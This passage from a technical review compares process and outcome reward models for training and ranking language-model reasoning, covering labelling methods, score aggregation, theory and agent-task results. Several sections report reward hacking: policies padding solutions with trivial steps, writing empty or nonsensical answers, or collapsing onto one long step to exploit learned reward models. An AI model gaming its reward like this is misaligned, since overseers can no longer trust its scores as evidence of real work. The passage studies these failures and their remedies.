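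Monte Carlo labels also take a lot of computation. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, labelling one solution means generating 80 more. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) report that collecting such data takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. *SCAN* (2025) addresses both the computation and the noise, and treats training on these labels as learning from noisy data.

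### Searching for the first error

If training uses only the steps up to the first error, not every step needs to be tested. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which finds that error by binary search. It samples continuations from the middle of a solution that ended in a wrong answer. If any reach the correct answer, it looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first.

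In one of their examples, a quarter of the continuations from step 4 succeed, half of those from step 6, and none from step 7, so the search places the error at step 7. For an eight-step solution with eight continuations per test, this takes 24 continuations, compared with 64 for testing every step. The reduction is larger for longer solutions because the number of tests rises with the logarithm of the number of steps. But a wrong test result does more damage than it would if every step were tested. If every continuation from a correct step 4 happens to fail, the search moves to the first half and places the error there.

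OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations and searches the failed ones for errors, building a tree of partial solutions. It favours failures that started from a promising point, by giving each one the priority

$$Q = 0.5^{\,1-m} \times 0.9^{\,\ell/500},$$

where $m$ is the Monte Carlo estimate at the starting point and $\ell$ is the length of the continuation in tokens. A 500-token failure gets 0.76 if it started from a point with an estimate of 0.75, but only 0.54 if the estimate was 0.25. A further term favours starting points that the search has rarely visited.

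Using the same computing budget for each method, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labels with OmegaPRM and 200,000 by testing every step, a 75-fold difference. The gain in useful information is probably smaller, because many labels in a tree come from solutions that begin with the same steps. Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of the labels.

### Judge models and consensus filtering

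A strong language model can also read a solution and label each step as right or wrong. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared these labels with human and Monte Carlo labels by training the same seven-billion-parameter model on each kind. They tested the trained models on ProcessBench, which requires finding the first wrong step, and on choosing among eight solutions.

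| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge model, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels gave by far the best ProcessBench score with the least data. Monte Carlo labels on the new data scored highest on best-of-8, but the scores are close, and choosing the most common final answer beat all four (66.2). ProcessBench tests whether steps are correct, while best-of-8 counts only final answers, which Monte Carlo labels are also based on.

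Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo estimates placed the first error at the same step. Only about 40% of the data remained, but training on it gave roughly the same ProcessBench score as training on all the judge's labels. But the two methods disagree when a completer recovers from a wrong step or fails after a correct one, so the filtered data will contain few examples of either.

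The filter may also help explain conflicting results on hard and soft labels. Wang and colleagues found little difference between them, while Luo and colleagues found that soft labels classified more steps correctly (70.1% compared with 63.3%). Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference before filtering but a large advantage for hard labels afterwards. When a solution reaches the right answer by luck after a wrong step, that step can get a hard label of 1 but a soft label of only 0.125. Once the judge has removed most such cases, hard labels lose their main weakness, while soft labels are still too low for correct steps in difficult problems.

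A judge model can label steps only as accurately as it can evaluate them. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* that using a judge merely passes a stronger model's abilities on to a weaker one.

### Formal verification

Kamoi and colleagues instead use software that can prove whether a step is valid. In one of their examples, the premises are that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A is true, and the task is to decide whether C follows. A language model gives two steps:

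1. A is true and A implies B, so B is true.
2. B is true and A implies B, so C is true.

To test a step, the software looks for a case in which the step's premises are true and its conclusion is false. No such case exists for step 1, so it is valid. One exists for step 2, with B true and C false, so it is invalid. The model should have used the premise that B implies C. Its final answer is still right because C follows from the original premises. A completer would probably reach that answer too, so Monte Carlo labeling could easily miss the error.

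With this method, called FOVER, Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 steps, half from logic problems and half from formal proofs about grade-school mathematics. They used the labels to train two language models to judge steps, then tested them on ordinary written solutions. The chance that a model scored a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen incorrect one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for the Llama model and from 75.9% to 85.8% for the Qwen model. When the models selected among seven solutions to each mathematics problem, accuracy rose by less than two percentage points. The labels are reliable and need no annotators or repeated sampling, but the method works only for problems that researchers can state in a formal language.

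### Step scores from final answers alone

The cheapest way to get step labels is to copy the final answer's label to every step, but this marks every step before a mistake as bad. Yuan and colleagues avoid step labels altogether. They train an outcome reward model whose score is an implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and compute the same ratio for each step:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

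where $y_t$ is step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. They prove that the running total of these step rewards, $q_t$, is a kind of average of the final reward $r$ over all the ways the starting model might continue:

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

This follows because $e^{r/\beta}$ equals $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the whole solution, which is the ratio for the steps so far times the ratio for the rest. The ratio for the rest averages to 1 over the starting model's continuations, so the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is the ratio for the steps so far.

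This average lies between the mean reward, which corresponds to a soft label, and the maximum, which corresponds to a hard label. Suppose six of eight equally likely continuations have a reward of 1 and two have a reward of 0. The mean is 0.75 and the maximum is 1. With $\beta = 1$ the formula gives 0.83, and with $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, it gives 0.99.

Yuan and colleagues argue that soft labels are too low and hard labels too high, so a value in between should be more accurate. But the theorem concerns the model's own rewards, so if the model has learned to overrate some solutions, it will also overrate the steps leading to them. The method beat their own version of Math-Shepherd in their best-of-N tests. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, two models built this way averaged about 31 on ProcessBench, roughly level with Math-Shepherd's model and far below the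 one trained on PRM800K.

Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *SPRM*, also start from final answers but try to measure how much each step contributed. They build on the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what a team member adds over every order in which the members could join. Reasoning steps have only one order, so the Shapley value reduces to the change in predicted success when a step is added. Estimation errors can easily make a helpful step look harmful. For example, a step might raise the true chance of success from 0.70 to 0.75 while a model estimates 0.74 before it and 0.72 after it.

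Bao and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict success from the whole solution at once. They represent each step as a vector $x_t$ and move all the steps together from a blank input $b$ to their actual values, adding up each step's effect on the prediction $v$ along the way:

$$\delta_t = (x_t - b)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial v}{\partial x_t}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Suppose a solution has three steps, and let $x_i$ be 1 when step $i$ is present and 0 when it is blank. Let $v = x_1x_2$, so that success requires the first two steps but not the third. The credits are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A correct but unnecessary step therefore gets no credit, although an annotator checking correctness would approve it.

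They discard a label if blanking out the step, with an adjustment for its links to nearby earlier steps, gives the opposite result. They also add a label for whether similar steps in other solutions tend to lead to success. On ProcessBench, labels based on changes in predicted success gave a score of 35.5. The integral raised it to 50.2, discarding inconsistent labels to 55.4, and adding the second label to 60.0. The last gain appeared only when the two scores had equal weight. With three quarters of the weight on the contribution score, the result was 54.7. The comparison with other process reward models omits Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels. It scores 73.5, though it has seven billion parameters and SPRM has four billion.

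*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) goes further and proposes training without final-answer labels either.

### A correct step or a promising one

A high step score can mean that the step is correct or that the solution is likely to succeed from there. Annotators, judge models and formal verification mainly address correctness, while Monte Carlo methods estimate the chance of success, which researchers call the step's value. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, define the two separately. In simplified form:

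$$\text{correctness}_t = P(\text{step } t \text{ is correct}), \qquad \text{value}_t = P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,t).$$

Unlike correctness, a step's value depends on which policy writes the rest of the solution. The triangle equations might have a value of 0 for a weak policy and 0.9 for a strong one. A developer who wants sound reasoning needs correctness labels. Value labels are useful for guiding a particular policy's search, but they go out of date as the policy improves.

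Yuan and colleagues instead use the change in value as the step reward. In the earlier example, value falls from 0.75 after step 3 to 0 after step 4, so step 4 gets −0.75.

Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict both correctness and value, using a judge model's labels for correctness and Monte Carlo labels for value. On PRMBench, a model trained only on correctness was better at detecting early errors, and one trained only on value was better at detecting later ones. This makes sense because a policy has more opportunity to recover from an early mistake, so the value may hardly drop.

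Liu and colleagues' survey sorts labelling methods by this distinction. Zheng and colleagues' survey combines the two meanings, describing process reward models as predicting "correctness, plausibility, or progress", and mentions the two signals separately only when describing Chen and colleagues' model.

### Turning step scores into one score

Best-of-N needs a single score for each solution. For step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, the usual rules give very different results.

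| Rule | Solution score |
|---|---|
| Product | 0.19 |
| Minimum | 0.3 |
| Last score | 0.9 |

If the scores measure correctness, step 3 is probably wrong and the solution deserves a low score. Multiplying the scores then gives the probability that every step is correct, provided each score is conditional on the earlier steps being correct. If the scores measure value, the solution's chance of success fell at step 3 and then recovered, so 0.9 is the best estimate of that chance. Multiplying values makes little sense because each one already reflects the steps before it.

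Using the wrong rule to combine step scores can change which solution ranks highest. Suppose a value model scores the steps of one solution 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, and those of another 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The first is much more likely to end correctly, but both the product and the minimum rank the second higher. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and minimum worked better for those trained on human or judge labels. However, with Monte Carlo labels, Wang and colleagues used the minimum and Luo and colleagues used the product.

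The choice between the product and the minimum of the step scores matters less. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. But the product penalizes longer solutions. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each give 0.60, while twenty give 0.36.

Zhang and colleagues also found that several process reward models, including Math-Shepherd's, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so under the minimum rule these models often acted like outcome reward models.

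### What counts as a step

These methods all need a way to divide a solution into steps, but written reasoning has no natural unit. Lightman and colleagues trained their language model to put each step on a new line. Zhang and colleagues split solutions at blank lines. For computer code, Bao and colleagues treated each function as a step.

How a solution is split into steps affects both labels and scores. A long step may contain a correct equation and a wrong one, and a single label can't show which is wrong. Shorter steps locate errors more precisely but take more work to label. They can also change how solutions rank. When a solution's score is the product of its step scores, splitting a line that scores 0.95 into two steps that each score 0.95 lowers the line's contribution to about 0.90, although the reasoning is the same.

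Luo and colleagues divided solutions into about 16 pieces of similar length, regardless of meaning. They had noticed that many steps in the Math-Shepherd data were not coherent units, and suspected that meaningful boundaries were unnecessary. This is plausible when labels estimate value, since a completer can continue from the middle of a sentence, but less so when they mark correctness, because half an equation can't be judged right or wrong.

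Liu and colleagues list other solutions. TVM gives every token its own value, CFPRM and HRM merge neighbouring steps, and ASPRM places boundaries according to the language model's confidence.

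## Whether process rewards give better results than outcome rewards

Step labels usually cost more than final-answer labels, so collecting them makes sense only if process rewards lead to better answers. The surveys disagree about whether they do. Zheng and colleagues write that process reward models "significantly improve RL training" on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. Liu and colleagues say that these models are better than outcome reward models at selecting answers but "do not outperform" them in online reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps generating new responses as it trains. Zhong and colleagues repeat DeepSeek's judgment that the extra overhead in training outweighs the benefit.

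Researchers disagree partly because they compare process rewards with different alternatives. A developer choosing among answers to a new problem has no answer key, so the alternative is an outcome reward model or a majority vote. During training, the developer can often check answers against a key, so the alternative is a verifiable reward, which is harder for a learned model to beat.

### Selecting answers

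Uesato and colleagues made an early comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Their policy wrote 96 solutions to each of 1,319 test problems. A majority vote gave the wrong final answer 22.3% of the time, an outcome reward model 14.8% and a process reward model 14.1%, a difference of about nine problems between the two reward models. Among solutions with the right answer, annotators found faulty reasoning in 4.4% of those from the outcome model and 3.5% of those from the process model, but they disagreed with each other too often for that difference to mean much.

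The study's design made a large gap between the process and outcome models unlikely. The process model started as a copy of the outcome model, and Uesato and colleagues then trained it on only 1,560 annotated solutions. The outcome model had also learned much of the information in the step labels. Its predictions agreed more closely with those labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on, though Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K.

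Lightman and colleagues found a clearer difference in 2023, using harder problems and reward models built on GPT-4. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, their process model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 competition problems, compared with 72.4% for their outcome model. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions each, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%. The outcome model did worse than the majority vote in calculus, chemistry and physics, and beat it overall only because of the mathematics competition questions.

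Those two models shared no training data. The process model was trained on PRM800K, which consists mostly of wrong-answer solutions that an earlier process model had scored highly. The outcome model was trained on a random sample of solutions about ten times as large. Lightman and colleagues also tried training the outcome model on PRM800K solutions mixed with random samples, but it performed no better. The 5.8-point gap therefore reflects differences in both the labels and the solutions used for training.

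"Let's Verify Step by Step" reports an experiment in which smaller models were trained on identical solutions and only the labels varied. One set of models learned from step labels supplied by a large process model, another from the large model's labels for whole solutions, and a third from final-answer checks. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, from one to 200 solutions per problem. Whole-solution labels from the large model came second, partly because it could reject solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The experiment supports the paper's main finding that process rewards give better results, but it compares labels on equal numbers of solutions, not at equal cost. Checking answers against a key costs much less than having a person check each step, so the same budget would label many more solutions.

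Liu and colleagues collect these and later results in a table and write in its caption that process models "consistently outperform" outcome models. The process model has the higher figure in all nine rows, but three rows, from a study by Setlur and colleagues, compare best-of-N using an outcome model with beam search using a process model. Because both the scorer and the search method differ, it's unclear how much each contributed. These three rows include the two largest gains, of 8 and 10 points. The average gain is 4.6 points across all nine rows and 3.3 without these three.

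The Setlur rows are still relevant to a developer because a process model can guide a beam search, which an ordinary outcome model does poorly. But they don't show that process models are better at scoring finished solutions. The table also lists Uesato and colleagues' result as best-of-96, although they used a weighted vote. They added up the predicted probabilities of correctness for each final answer, took the answer with the largest total, and picked the highest-scoring solution that reached it. This method benefits from agreement among the 96 solutions whichever reward model is used, which may have narrowed the gap between the process and outcome models.

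Bao and colleagues ran a newer controlled test, in programming. They trained two copies of a language model on the same 4,697 programs. The first copy learned to give every step the program's final pass-or-fail label, and the second learned from the researchers' estimates of how much each step contributed. The two did about equally well when choosing among four candidates per problem. With 32 candidates, the second copy picked a working program 52.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for the first. The difference is only about five of the 134 test problems. Neither copy had any human step labels, so the gain came from using the same outcome information differently.

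### What the surveys' claims about training rest on

Zheng and colleagues base their claim about reinforcement learning on studies in mathematics, programming, database queries and information retrieval. They describe each method but give no figures, and usually don't say what the researchers compared it with. Their section on training does not discuss DeepSeek's decision to leave out process rewards.

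Liu and colleagues state in their opening summary that process models do not outperform outcome models in online training, probably because small datasets leave the process models poorly trained. They are more cautious in their analysis, where they call the matter "under debate" and cite two studies in favour of process rewards, Math-Shepherd and PURE. The main evidence on the other side is DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason from fixed checks of its answers. It shows that a policy can learn a great deal without process rewards, but it did not use a learned outcome model for reasoning, so it can't show that such a model is as good as a process model.

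Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process reward models in training. One policy learned from the whole solutions that the outcome model scored highest. The other learned from solutions built one step at a time, keeping whichever of 96 candidates for each step the process model scored highest. When each policy's reward model also selected its final answers, the error rates were 12.7% for the first policy and 12.9% for the second. This result fits Liu and colleagues' summary better than the evidence they cite for it, although the process model was trained on very few human labels.

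The same experiments suggest that training on a learned outcome model's scores can produce better reasoning than training on the answer key used to build that model. Some policies started from a language model prompted with only five worked examples, instead of one fine-tuned on thousands of human-written solutions. After these policies were trained on the answer key alone, 12.4% of their right answers came from faulty reasoning, compared with 5.5% after training on the outcome model's scores. The evidence is weak, because the first figure could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on how many annotators had to find a fault for the reasoning to count as faulty. The result is plausible, though, because this outcome model had partly learned to recognize good steps.

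DeepSeek gave three reasons for leaving process rewards out of R1. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels don't scale. Third, a policy will learn to exploit a learned process reward model, and retraining that model takes more computation and complicates the system. DeepSeek agreed that process reward models help to rank answers and guide searches, but found their advantage in large-scale training too small to justify the added computation. It described this as a lesson from its own attempts, not as proof that process rewards cannot work.

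These reasons don't apply equally everywhere. An agent that clicks buttons or types commands already works in separate steps, so the steps are easy to define. Labels have also become cheaper since R1. The risk of exploitation remains, and it depends partly on how developers turn step scores into a reward.

### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Reinforcement learning usually trains a policy to maximize its total reward. If every step earns a positive score, a longer solution can earn more than a better one. The invented scores below show this for a policy that pads a faulty solution with trivial steps.

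| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps, each scored 0.90 | 3.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Three sound steps scored 0.95 and a wrong one scored 0.10 | 2.95 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| The same faulty solution with six trivial steps added, each scored 0.95 | 8.65 | 0.87 | 0.10 |

The padded solution has the highest sum of the three even though it contains an error. The sound solution still has the highest average, but padding nearly closes the gap. Only the minimum gives the policy no reason to pad. If steps can also earn negative scores, a policy may instead stop after very few steps to avoid losing points. Liu and colleagues cite studies that observed both padding and early stopping.

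PURE, a method by Cheng and colleagues, uses the minimum of the step rewards instead of their sum. According to Zheng and colleagues, the PURE paper argues that summing step rewards encourages reward hacking. Liu and colleagues report that combining PURE's process rewards with verifiable rewards improved accuracy in mathematics.

*PRPO* (2026) objects that using the minimum step score discards too much information. Step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 have the same minimum as 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, although the first solution has one weak step and the second has four. The paper attributes the collapse of training on process rewards alone to fluctuating step scores, which can push the policy in conflicting directions. Many algorithms subtract an average from each score, so a step that scores 0.6 when the average is 0.7 becomes less likely, even if the step is sound and the solution succeeds.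 PRPO therefore ties the step rewards to the final outcome. The paper argues that without this link, even perfectly estimated step scores are unsafe for this kind of training.

Another remedy, which Liu and colleagues call Delta, rewards the change in score from one step to the next. Suppose the estimated chance of success is 0.50 at the start and 0.75, 0.60 and 1.00 after each of three steps. The rewards are 0.25, −0.15 and 0.40, which add up to 0.50. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total is always the last score minus the first. A trivial step leaves the estimated chance of success unchanged, so its reward is zero. The policy can still increase its total reward by getting the reward model to give an inflated final score, but not by simply writing more steps.

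### Whether outcome models resist hacking better

Zheng and colleagues rate outcome reward models as the hardest to hack. They base this on ground-truth checks and the spread of text lengths in PRM800K, but neither shows what happens when a policy trains against a learned model. Better support comes from research they cite elsewhere in the survey, which found that process models tend to give longer steps higher scores.

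*ScalePRM* (2025) reports a more direct test, with generative reward models that gave one verdict on each solution. When answers could take any format, policies exploited every version. The policies trained with process models reached the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps without a matching improvement in problem-solving. The one trained with an outcome model progressed smoothly until about step 400, then suddenly collapsed. The outcome model was therefore exploited later than the process models, as Zheng and colleagues would expect.

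As part of the fix, the researchers required exactly one marked answer, with nothing after it. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a process-aware version of their reward model then produced a better policy than training it with the answer key. Adding explicit step scores caused a different problem. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward and the overall verdict 60%, solutions kept getting longer as the reward rose, as expected from an average (see the table above).

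How a policy exploits a process model can also depend on how that model was trained. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares a model trained on human step labels with one trained without any labels. With the human-labeled model, the policy learned to write empty or nonsensical responses. With the unsupervised model, it eventually wrote a single reasoning step and stopped. The researchers then trained a third model on the PRM800K solutions, using the unsupervised model's labels instead of the human ones. The trivial responses disappeared, but the policy began to put its entire solution into one long step. A process model that scores only one step is in effect an outcome model, so the policy no longer received the detailed feedback that process rewards are meant to provide.

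### Learning step scores from outcomes

Another reason process rewards might add little in training, according to Liu and colleagues, is that developers can often derive step signals from outcomes. One of their examples is PRIME, by Cui and colleagues. It trains an implicit reward model on whether final answers were right, uses that model to compute a reward for every token, and adds these rewards to the outcome reward. PRIME keeps updating the reward model as the policy changes. This answers part of DeepSeek's objection about retraining, because each update needs only new final-answer labels.

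*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives stronger evidence that outcomes can teach step-level judgment. A four-billion-parameter language model reasons about a solution, labels each step, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only that last prediction. Because checking the steps helps the model predict the outcome, its step labels improve too. After training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, the model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, higher than every trained process reward model in the comparison and higher than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 with prompting alone. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which learned from filtered step labels, scored 73.5.

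This weakens the case for buying step labels, at least in mathematics, but not the case for step rewards, because a signal derived entirely from outcomes can still help a policy learn faster by identifying which steps to change. Liu and colleagues accept this point, and say it is unclear whether process reward models have given weak results in training because of a fundamental limit or poor implementation.

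### A theorem on outcome and process supervision

The theoretical argument that Liu and colleagues cite comes from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They consider a fixed dataset of attempts at a task, each with $H$ steps. Every step has a true reward, but the dataset records only the total for each attempt. The learner finds a step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then uses it to evaluate other policies. Up to a constant, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error for a policy $\pi$ is at most

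$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average total reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers. The coverage term $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy reaches a state and takes an action there to how often the data-collecting policy does. If the new policy takes an action in some state in 30% of attempts and the data-collecting policy does so in only 3%, $C(\pi)$ is at least 10. The bound then requires at least ten times as much data as it would if the two policies behaved alike.

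Methods that learn from the reward for each step also need data in proportion to this coverage term. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from total rewards is no harder, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps, $H$. Those factors can be large in practice, since the bound requires eight times as much data when $H$ doubles.

The result is surprising because errors in the fitted step rewards could cancel out. For example, the function could overrate the first half of every attempt by 0.5, underrate the second half by 0.5, and still match every total. This error is harmless because it cancels for every policy. A harmful error would overrate some beginnings and not others. But if many beginnings and endings pass through the same state, the data contain them in different combinations, so the errors would cancel in only some of them and the other fitted totals would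 be wrong.

This mixing doesn't happen in a language model, because its state is all the text so far, and two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Suppose a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of ten steps in a response. In a game where many routes lead to the same positions, the coverage term could stay at 2. For text it would be $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and it would double with every further step. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, for language models that add one token at a time, step-level coverage essentially reduces to coverage of whole responses. The theorem still holds, but it may require far too much data to be useful. The same coverage term applies to methods that see step rewards, so this doesn't favour process rewards either.

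The theorem also defines process supervision differently from most of the experiments, because it requires the step rewards to add up to the outcome. If the only true reward in a maths problem is for the final answer, every earlier step has a reward of zero, and recording the step rewards adds no information. An annotator who marks step 3 as wrong supplies information that this definition leaves out.

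In their second main result, which is closer to practice, Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step by its advantage leads to the same best policy as the original reward. A step's advantage is how much it raises the expected final reward under some fixed policy. Delta's reward has this form when its scores accurately estimate the chance of success. Jia and colleagues also show that rewarding each step by its value, the expected final reward itself, can produce a worse policy. Many automatic labels estimate value, so a developer can't safely add them up as rewards.

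The equivalence also has limits when the learner has to collect its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that explores efficiently from outcomes alone under certain conditions, but it also constructs a two-step task where this is impossible. If the reward function has $d$ parameters, the number of attempts needed for this task grows exponentially with $d$ when the learner sees only outcomes, but with $d^2$ when it sees step rewards. The task may be unlike anything a language model encounters, but it shows that outcomes are not always enough.

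### Recent results in mathematics and agent tasks

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares five mixtures of rewards for a small language model on GSM8K. The untrained model solved 33.1% of the test problems.

| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |

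Process rewards alone gave the best result, ten points above outcome rewards alone. This seems to conflict with PRPO's warning that training on process rewards alone collapses, so the danger must depend on how the rewards are designed. In the second row, a small amount of process reward unexpectedly made the policy worse than none. Either the two rewards interfere with each other at that weight, or results vary by several points between training runs. If they vary that much, the ten-point lead is less certain.

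Process rewards should help more in agent tasks, where an agent may take dozens of actions before it learns whether it succeeded. In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate a computer and to play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. A language model judged each action three times, answering 1 for progress and −1 for an error or no progress. Each action's reward was the average of the three judgments plus the outcome of the whole attempt, also scored 1 or −1.

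If an attempt succeeds but two of the three judgments on an action are negative, that action gets a reward of $1 - \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.67$. An action with three positive judgments in a failed attempt gets 0. With these weights, the judgments can never give an action in a successful attempt a lower reward than one in a failed attempt. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses the same formula for other agents and shows the judge what happened after each action.

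In both tasks, this combined reward trained a better policy than the outcome alone. Wang and colleagues also varied the weight on the judgments in ALFWorld. The policy succeeded 54.1% of the time with the standard weight, 53.3% with four times that weight and 48.0% with a quarter of it. Step scores alone even beat verifiable outcomes, but the judge had learned partly from outcomes, so outcome information still reached the policy through the judge's scores.

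Their results also support the idea that a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. In ALFWorld, the judge's accuracy on individual actions was 47.0% when they left it fixed, 52.4% when they trained it alongside the policy, and 56.4% when they also adjusted the difficulty of the tasks. The policy's success rate rose too, from 51.1% to 55.6% and then 60.2%. The computer tasks followed the same pattern. Changing the tasks can help the policy directly, so the support comes from the first comparison, between the fixed judge and the trained one.

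*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) reports that verifiable process rewards beat outcome rewards in software and command-line tasks. In the software tasks, the policy trained with outcome rewards improved for 15 steps but fell back to near its starting level by step 20, while the policy trained with process rewards improved for all 30 steps. The paper suggests that outcome rewards had reinforced bad intermediate actions. However, the outcome-reward policy collapsed so early that it was easy to beat, and better training settings might have stabilized it.

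A policy can also receive step rewards without a process reward model. *AttnSR* (2026) selects which steps to reward using attention, the language model's measure of how much it draws on each earlier part of the text. The final outcome determines whether those steps gain or lose reward. On ALFWorld, this raised success from 91.2% with ordinary PPO to 97.1%, and the benefit depended on which steps received the reward.

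*AttnSR* and *RLAnything* both trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld. The outcome-only baseline in *AttnSR* reached 91.2%, while the full *RLAnything* system, which includes step rewards, reached 60.2% on familiar kinds of task and 63.6% on unfamiliar ones. These figures don't show that outcome rewards are better, because the two studies trained and tested their agents differently. But the gap between the studies is several times larger than the gain from step rewards within *AttnSR*. If an outcome baseline is poorly tuned, an improvement attributed to process rewards could easily be one that better training settings would also have brought.

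## Generative and rubric-based reward models

A process reward model can show which step is probably wrong, but its score does not explain the mistake. A generative reward model generates a written explanation, which people can read, before it gives a score. This often makes the score more accurate. But generating the explanation takes extra computation, and the explanation can be poor even when the score is right.

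### From a written judgment to a number

The simplest method is to ask a language model whether a solution is correct and use the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. The softmax function computes this probability from the logits $z$ of all the words $v$ in the model's vocabulary:

$$p(\text{Yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}} \approx \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}).$$

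The approximation holds when nearly all the probability is on "Yes" and "No". With logits of 2.0 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No", the score is $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same logistic function to compare two responses, but here the function compares two verdicts on one response.

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) had a model, GenRM, write a critique of a solution, then used the probability of "Yes" given that critique as the score. GenRM is an outcome reward model because it gives one score for the whole solution.

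In one GenRM example, the problem is to calculate how much a man saves each month by replacing a $60 cable package with streaming services. He pays $10 for Netflix and gets 20% off Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each. The solution treats $10 as the price of the pair, so it counts $8 for them instead of $16 and gives the saving as $42 instead of $34. A discriminative reward model scored this solution 0.999, while GenRM identified the mistake in its critique and scored the solution 0.0015.

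Critiques can also be wrong, so the researchers sampled 32 per solution and averaged the "Yes" probabilities. If three critiques lead to probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05, the average is 0.37, although the first critique alone would have led to approval. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) reports that counting "Yes" verdicts also works well. If each critique is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time. More votes don't help if the critiques all make the same mistake.

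Other generative reward models compare two responses and pick the better one. To reward a single response this way, a developer needs another response to compare it with. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared each of the policy's responses with one that another language model had written in advance, and gave a reward of 1 for a win and −1 otherwise. This reward ignores the margin of victory and becomes less informative as the policy improves. Its variance falls from 1 when the policy wins half the comparisons to 0.19 when it wins 95%.

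### How generative reward models learn to judge

GenRM was trained by next-token prediction on examples that each contained a problem, a solution, a critique and the correct verdict. The training data also included problems paired with correct solutions, to train the model to solve problems as well as check them.

Human critiques are expensive, so Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write critiques of solutions to grade-school problems and kept those whose verdicts were right. A guessed verdict would pass this filter half the time, so to get better critiques, they also showed Gemini a reference solution that reached the right answer. They left the reference solution out of GenRM's training examples because GenRM would not have one when judging new problems.

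RM-R1, a family of generative reward models from 2025, was trained by reinforcement learning on its verdicts. Each model reads a prompt and two responses, reasons about them, and names the better one. According to Liu and colleagues, it also writes its own rubric before judging. The training reward is verifiable because it depends on whether the verdict matches the preference label. If the model judges one pair eight times and picks the labelled winner five times, training makes all five of those judgments more likely, including any that reached the right verdict for a bad reason.

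### Comparisons with discriminative models

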